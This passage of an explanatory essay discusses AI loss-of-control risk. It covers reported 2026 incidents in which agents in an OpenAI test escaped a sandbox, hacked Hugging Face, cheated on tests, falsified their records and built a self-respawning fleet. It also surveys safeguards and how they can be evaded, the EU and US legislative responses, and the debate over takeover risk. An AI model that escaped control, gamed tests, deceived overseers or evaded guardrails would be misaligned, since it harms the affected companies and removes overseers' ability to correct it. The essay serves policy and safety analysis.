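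When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, as a graph showing which action led to which. Thirteen agents that each took 100 actions would have a total of 1,300. A central controller can keep this count for the helpers it starts. But OpenAI meant its July agents to work alone, so it would have counted each one's actions separately, even though 1,200 of them shared a message board. Osogami has no solution for agents that begin to collaborate by chance. A limit on each agent might still have reduced the damage, because many of them spent days on tasks they couldn't solve.

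### Short horizons and imitation

Other proposals would give the agent less reason to take control. The most direct is to shorten its planning horizon. In a design that Cohen calls Boxed Myopic AI, the agent works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the world, but nothing outside the room can change its reward.

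Cohen thinks people could build this. But a person has to carry every result out of the room, which rules out jobs like running servers, where the agent has to act on outside machines every hour. Companies would therefore be under pressure to use something less restrictive.

The design needs both the short horizon and the sealed room. OpenAI's July agents seem to have focused mainly on one test, but their sandbox let them reach the internet and the test gave them days to use it. A short horizon alone may keep an agent from seeking long-term control, but not from breaking into a company within hours.

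A second proposal is to train a system only to imitate people. Predicting what a skilled engineer would do may require greater-than-human intelligence, but Cohen argues that the resulting actions will be only about as effective as the engineer's. Many such imitators working together would resemble an organisation of people, which could still do harm, particularly if it worked very fast and its members imitated people who cheat.

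Imitation also stops being a reliable safeguard when developers add reinforcement learning. Cohen calls today's language models an "unholy hybrid" of the two, and thinks that retraining an imitator towards another objective could bring out abilities it had not been using. Developers have a strong commercial reason to do this, since a system that outperforms an engineer is worth more than one that matches an engineer.

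Whether AI systems maximise a reward or imitate people matters for scalable oversight, in which weaker systems supervise slightly stronger ones, up through several levels. Cohen thinks this would fail with advanced RL agents. If the strongest agent gained control of the rewards, it could give every supervisor the maximum reward for doing nothing. Supervisors that imitated people wouldn't be maximising a reward, so the strongest agent couldn't influence them this way.

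### Agents that don't take the best-looking plan

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which keeps an agent from choosing extreme plans. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what engineers do when a server fails. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Seizing the scoring program might earn the most reward, but engineers almost never do that, so the agent almost never picks it.

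No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. This gives a limit on the risk:

chance of disaster ≤ (chance under ordinary behaviour) / q

If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, an agent with q = 0.01 picks a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 times. Lowering q to 0.0001 raises that limit to once in 100, so a designer who wants better plans has to accept more risk. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent chooses each step separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular ten-step plan can become up to 10^10 times as likely, which makes the limit useless.

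Ordinary behaviour also has to be safe. For example, an agent that sampled from Claude Opus 4.6's usual behaviour on the hard programming task in METR's report would mostly cheat.

Risk aversion works differently. In the earlier example, an agent could earn 800 by complying or take a 90 per cent chance of earning 990 by seizing control, which averages 891. If the agent instead values any total above 800 the same as 800, seizing control is worth only 720 to it, so it complies.

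But the same aversion to risk can lead the agent to seize control if obeying seems riskier. If the agent thought there was a 20 per cent chance that people would shut it down at once even if it complied, complying would be worth 640 and seizing control would again look better.

Cohen's pessimistic agent judges each action by its worst case across the agent's hypotheses about what reward means. Suppose an agent gives a 90 per cent chance to the hypothesis that reward is whatever number reaches it, and 10 per cent to the hypothesis that reward is the number on the magic box. Tampering is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.8 under both. An agent that averages over its hypotheses values tampering at 0.9, so it tampers. A pessimistic agent values tampering at 0, so it keeps working.

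This protection ends if the agent judges the box hypothesis too unlikely to consider. Making it consider more hypotheses is safer, but almost any useful action turns out badly under at least one of them, so the agent would keep handing its work back to a person.

### Learning what people want

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Suppose the server agent thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting alone is worth 2 on average. If the agent lets an engineer veto the plan, and the engineer always judges correctly, a bad plan is stopped and yields zero instead of −10, which raises the average to 6.

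The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident or the engineer makes more mistakes. If the engineer judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10e, so asking is better only when e is below 0.4. If the agent is already 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, asking is better only when e is below 0.05. Another danger is that the agent could be wrongly confident because its initial beliefs about people's values contain an error.

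Designers would therefore want the agent to stay uncertain for as long as people might need to correct it, which is difficult if the agent learns quickly. Everitt and colleagues found that the agent must also correctly interpret what people tell it, even after it has had a chance to influence them.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues propose an AI without goals, a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than change it. It would develop theories to explain what it has observed and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would be trained to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, which they hope would keep it from learning to deceive from people.

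Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an agent. For example, before the server agent deleted a set of logs, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause harm and block it if the estimate was too high. The guardrail would have no reward of its own, so the agent could not offer it more reward in exchange for approving a harmful action.

Even an accurate guardrail would have trouble with a long plan. If it allowed any action with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, 500 actions just under that limit would together carry a risk of almost 40 per cent, assuming the chances were independent. The guardrail would have to evaluate whole plans, but an agent might divide a plan among helpers. The guardrail also couldn't stop an agent on any machine where the agent's actions didn't pass through it.

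Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. The proposal is still a research plan, so its safety depends on whether developers can build a system that is accurate enough to be useful and has no goals of its own. Using it as a guardrail is probably easier to try first, because people could compare its warnings with known cases of misconduct.

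### Tracing and stopping delegates

Even if an agent is designed safely, people may not know which helper agents it has started. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has separate principles for multi-agent stability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. To meet them for a chain of agents, people would need to know who started each helper, what it may do and how to stop it, so a log and an off switch on the top agent would not be enough.

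One way to provide this is an agent ID, a credential that the agent has to show whenever it uses a service. The server company could sign one for its main agent. Each helper would get its own, naming the agent that started it and the company responsible. A helper's credential could grant only permissions that its parent has. If the company barred the main agent from the internet, none of its helpers could go online either. Services could also charge the helpers' spending to a single budget, so that starting more agents wouldn't raise a daily limit.

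Credentials can also make agents easier to stop. If they expire every ten minutes unless the company renews them, staff can stop renewing them, and within ten minutes every helper will lose access to the services that check credentials. This works even if a helper never receives a stop order or would disobey one. However, a fault in the renewal system would also stop useful work, which could be dangerous if the agents were running a cooling plant.

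This wouldn't work on a computer that doesn't require the credential. A copy running on a hacked television box could keep running after its credential expired. Agents could also use stolen credentials. The July agents used some they had found exposed online, so Hugging Face's systems would have treated them as legitimate users. Signatures are also of little use if nobody checks them.

Only the owner can stop a helper that belongs to another company, so the server company and the electricity supplier would have to agree in advance on whom to contact, which orders to honour and how quickly. Agent IDs would help the companies find each other, and would probably be most useful in ordinary accidents, where nobody is trying to hide.

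### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act lists loss of control as a risk developers must address, and it places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties had already applied for a year.

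Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation of a model.

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. The requests ask about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its AI Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

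The European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act doesn't specify what happens when a model leaves a sandbox and reaches the real world by itself. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal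 certainty.

The Commission's reading would fit the risk better, since unreleased models did much of the damage in 2026. It would also stop developers from avoiding the Act by keeping their most capable agents in-house. But a court may not accept that a model nobody can buy is on the market. The Act would be even harder to apply to the UK AI Security Institute's test, because a British public body ran it, and the reported requests concern OpenAI's and Anthropic's own incidents.

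Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell therefore seems too pessimistic in telling MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines, and that it can't keep a model off the European market. He has a stronger point when he says that taking a model off the market may not matter if it remains available on the internet. Neither a fine nor a recall would stop agents in the middle of an attack.

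### Two American bills

Two U.S. bills from July 2026 would give the federal government power over dangerous models. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is broader. The table compares the first bill's text with the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the second.

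| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training cost over $100 million in computing, and the company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What companies report | Covered incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control; large developers also report catastrophic risks from internal use |
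| When the government can step in | After a covered incident | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What it can order | A slowdown or shutdown | A suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use |
| Largest penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Kill Switch bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu's office said that the bill addresses the problems behind it. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. However, the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment,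 so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out.

The revenue rule, read literally, creates another gap. A model that goes on sale in 2026 has no revenue from 2025, so its developer would have no duties for it until 2027 at the earliest. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this by regulation, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

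The exclusion for tests would also apply to the UK institute's case and Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's October cases are more likely to count where they came from ordinary internal work with a model the company sells. The bill's definition of loss of control includes an AI system altering safety restrictions without authorisation. Some of the agents in those cases did something close to this when they worked around limits.

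Even a bill without these gaps might have changed little in July. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but the people who could give the order didn't know they needed to. The company disclosed the attack a day after its staff found the stolen credentials, well within the 15 days the bill allows. A capable model might also copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but it doesn't require companies to be able to find any copies.

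One of its less noticed provisions would oblige the department to consider requiring companies to switch operations that depend on a model over to a backup or an earlier version. This could help with passive loss of control, because without such a fallback a government might hesitate to shut down an agent that hospitals or utilities relied on.

The FRONTIER Act fits the 2026 incidents better. Its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident and doesn't exclude tests, although it excludes deception during a designed evaluation. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack if the model passed the computing threshold. It is less certain that the attack would have justified an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack caused nothing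 close to that, so officials would have had to base their case for an order on what the agents might do next.

The bill would also make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The July agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so this process is better suited to a danger that builds over weeks.

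Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends, but it was still in committee. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised bill would let states keep stronger protections, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, but its text had not yet been published.

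Moran also introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The act might have covered the July attack if it counted incidents during tests. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

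None of these measures would ban long-term planning agents. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would let the government suspend a model's development for 90 days at a time. But each suspension would require a written finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agent behaved well whenever it suspected a test, officials might not have the evidence for that finding until the agent had already acted.

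## How far are these incidents from a lasting loss of control?

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and by the end of July OpenAI had shut down every version it could find of the model mainly responsible. For a loss of control to last, agents would have to survive that kind of response. They would also need aims that outlive a single task, and a supply of power, chips and repairs that people couldn't cut off. The agents of 2026 showed some persistence and were sometimes hard to remove, but they had no independent supply of electricity or hardware.

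### Aims and survival

The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test, so their reason for attacking ended when the test did. But other agents later took up one of their projects. The July agents had tried to replace the test's impossible programs with easier ones, and investigators never saw them succeed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, says that by OpenAI's account, agents built on a different model found the old message board on 19 July, continued the work and got the easier programs loaded.

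No single agent held that aim throughout. Each group passed it to the next through the notes, so a lasting aim may not require a long-lived agent. But the later agents apparently had to pass the same kind of test, so the notes were useful to them. An aim would last for years only if agents with unrelated jobs adopted it, and in Vaid's experiments even a habit of cheating weakened when a new agent took over.

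The agents were harder to remove from Hugging Face than the two-day figure suggests. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, quotes Hugging Face's technical report as describing a "self-respawning fleet" that the agents had built across 11 machines. Deleting individual programs wouldn't have stopped it, and Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. The fleet could resist a casual clean-up, but that is much less than surviving a determined one. METR judged in the spring that a large rogue deployment could not survive a determined clean-up.

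People may not mount a determined response in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a frontier AI company. In the exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The institute rates warning signs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control.

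### Power, chips and repairs

An agent that people are trying to remove can't count on them to keep its computers running. Losing electricity or cooling would affect it almost at once, but worn-out chips would take much longer to matter. If 8 per cent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about eight years. The agent could therefore put off making new chips, but it would need somebody to keep the power on from the first day.

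Making new chips would be far harder than seizing a data centre. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on parts from a large network of suppliers. Taking over the factories wouldn't be enough, because much of what their staff know isn't written down.

Clark points out that an AI system running on stolen computing power would also need robots, or people willing to work for it, to do physical work. For example, he suggests it might pay people to wear a new kind of glove that records their hand movements and fingertip pressure.

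Electricians who think they work for an ordinary data centre would keep an agent running without knowing it. The agent's dependence on human labour therefore protects people only if they find out what is happening and are able to stop work. An agent would need its own industry if it were in open conflict with humanity, but not if it stayed hidden, and the most worrying forecasts are about hidden agents.

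### Why Cotra thinks the gap is closing

Cotra found about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, many of which kept working together after they had the answers to their tasks. Before the investigation, she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, perhaps to steal those answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the agents' obsessive attention to the scorer surprised even her. She had also never seen agents work so hard to falsify their own records.

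Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than half of the way from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Her judgement combined several things, including the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long they pursued their aims and how much they deceived. These have no common unit, and the second half could be far harder than the first. Her comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast agents' behaviour changed than of how far it remains from a takeover.

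Her forecast is more precise. She thinks agents may already be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. If they can't yet, she thinks they quite likely will be able to within six months unless security improves dramatically. She made this forecast soon after the investigators' report came out in late August, so the six months end in about March 2027. It concerns what agents could do and doesn't predict a takeover by then.

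On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she describes how a lasting loss of control could follow. Perhaps 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hidden agents use the company's computing power without anyone noticing. When the company trains a new model, the agents recruit it, or tamper with its training data beforehand. The company also hands more of its research to AI, until the hidden agents in effect control what the company builds. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems.

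The size of the hidden group matters a lot. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at a time, so 100 hidden agents would equal about 0.3% of the known number, and 10,000 would equal about a third. The scenario also requires the agents to keep pursuing some goal after their original task ends. Cotra suggests that a group formed to help others cheat on a test could gradually shift to preserving itself, because groups that did so would last longer. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it.

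She finds it reassuring that the July agents barely thought about humans, but she suspects this was only because of what the agents had read. They took their ideas about the scorer from a paper describing automated checks. She expects they would have tried just as hard to fool people if the paper had said that people would read the transcripts, as METR's staff do. Nobody can check this on the main model because OpenAI has blocked access to it.

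OpenAI's "warning shot" is a narrower claim than Cotra's. The company says that, without proper safeguards, agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed, and that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. OpenAI's technical report calls the behaviour an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents. But the combination may not be that rare. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention other OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki, and some that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

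OpenAI and Cotra agree on many remedies, including improving security and training agents to stop when a task is impossible. Cotra puts more weight on the agents' motives. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still want the same things.

### Why others think the gap is wide

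The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI will keep getting more capable but distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that an agent gains power only if people connect it to other systems, so people can limit its reach even if they never learn to control its goals.

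They would do this with methods engineers already use: an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, automatic cut-offs stop it when something looks wrong, and people can reverse its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They also expect dangerous agents to fail early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a factory. They think agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise one objective over a long period, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument, would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

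The 2026 incidents support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The agents got as far as they did because of shared credentials, missing monitors and warnings that staff didn't pass on, all of which ordinary security practice can fix. But the incidents count against their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, and no customer had decided to trust it. An agent can do harm before anyone trusts it with important work if the company testing it leaves security gaps it can use.

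RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tested the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

It found nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all the world's 12,000-plus warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. To cause extinction, an AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very strong greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable.

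Vermeer's team concluded that it would be immensely hard, though possible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to intend this, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed. No agent in the 2026 incidents had such an aim or could have kept running without people.

However, a lasting loss of control doesn't require extinction. Many people could survive and still be unable to take back the systems that run their lives, so the finding about nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it seems. But a war that destroyed power stations and chip factories would also harm the AI.

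Another sceptical argument is that defenders also have AI. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI cut several days of work on its response to a matter of hours, which let it keep pace with the attackers. The company first tried frontier models, but their safeguards against cyberattacks also hindered defensive work. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that such restrictions take tools away from defenders while determined attackers train their own models.

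AI is useful for defence only to the extent that people can trust it. Cotra and her colleagues had to analyse the attack with a model that had taken part in it. She worries that hidden agents could plant instructions in the material such a model reads. The model also makes careless mistakes, so its users might assume that a deliberate omission was careless too.

The July agents' motives are also open to some doubt. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport objects that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached their answer. Talk of a "swarm" or of sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that agents care about a group. Investigators also relied heavily on written reasoning in finding no plan for lasting power, so the same doubt applies to that reassuring result. What the agents did to Hugging Face's servers is documented, whatever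 their motives were.

### What the probability estimates measure

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

- people can build capable, strategically aware agents that plan (65 per cent)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent)
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 per cent)
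- some of the agents seek power and do enormous damage (65 per cent)
- this grows until humanity permanently loses power (40 per cent)
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent)

The probabilities of all the steps multiply to about 5 per cent. The first five steps, which together describe a lasting loss of control, multiply to 5.4 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The 2026 incidents are evidence mainly about whether safe agents are hard to build and whether unsafe ones seek power. They are much weaker evidence about the fifth step, which is whether unsafe agents would survive human resistance.

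Small disagreements about each step can produce very different totals. Suppose one person gives four steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives each step 0.8:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036, or 3.6 per cent

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 per cent

The second total is more than eleven times the first, though neither person was close to certain about any step. Raising only Carlsmith's two 40 per cent steps to 60 per cent would increase his total from 5 to nearly 12 per cent.

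The probability of each step also assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is easy to forget. If agents had already taken over an AI company unnoticed, its security would have to be poor, so their next move would be more likely to work than it seems today. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to a lasting loss of control. If two independent routes each had a 3.6 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 7 per cent.

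Other published figures mostly concern different events. Franzen (2026) reports two of the most discussed from September in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column arguing that people using AI to hurt one another is the greater worry.

| Who, and when | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%; more than 10% in 2022 |
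| Forecasters cited by Vermeer | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Often 0 to 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI within a decade | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, September 2026 | AI taking over the entire internet | Possible in 6 to 12 months; no probability given |
| Ajeya Cotra, after the August 2026 report | Agents able to keep up a covert rogue deployment within six months | "Quite likely", unless security improves dramatically |

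Hubinger's estimate implies a much higher yearly risk than Carlsmith's first one. Spread evenly over the years each covers, Carlsmith's 5 per cent is about 0.1 per cent a year and Hubinger's 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that covers whatever AI becomes over ten years, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the July agents were.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such numbers mean much. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. They think research could likewise show whether the real risk from misaligned AI is zero. Vermeer's team also doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

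### What would change each side's mind

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens when AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overcome the limits their argument relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of those limits, such as the time needed to test something in the real world, lie outside the AI, so a better model can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if the loop happens.

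*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out what the two groups agree on. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if AI as flexible and reliable as the best humans is in use within a decade. The three co-authors from the AI 2027 side give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of such AI. They also expect every method of control except alignment to fail as AI grows more superhuman.

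The two groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies now expect to hand all of their AI research over to agents in 2027 or 2028. The sceptical case depends on people controlling what agents can reach, so it would be much weaker if companies did this without better safeguards. Both groups also expected AI to be mostly a tool that couldn't work alone for long periods until it matched the best humans, but the July agents worked for days without direction.

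Several observations would help to settle the dispute:

| Observation | Which view it would support |
|---|---|
| A hidden deployment survives weeks of active searching | The gap is closing |
| Agents with unrelated tasks keep pursuing an aim they found in old notes | The gap is closing |
| In a repeat of the July test, agents who learn that people read their records set out to deceive those people | The gap is closing |
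| Testers playing a malicious agent, with the best models to help them, can't keep a deployment hidden at any of the large companies | The gap is wide |
| A company automates nearly all its AI research, and progress speeds up only modestly | The gap is wide |
| AI still can't beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests | The gap is wide |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predicted the last of these. They don't count tests in which AI persuades people to give to charity, because people often do that anyway. The prediction matters because an agent without robots would need people to do risky work for it.

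Cotra's forecast will be hard to score. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by March 2027, agents may be unable to set one up, may be able to but have no reason to, or may have set one up without anyone noticing. Repeating David Rein's Anthropic exercise at several companies with current models would directly test whether agents can set one up. It wouldn't test whether they would do so, or whether they would still do so once their task was over.
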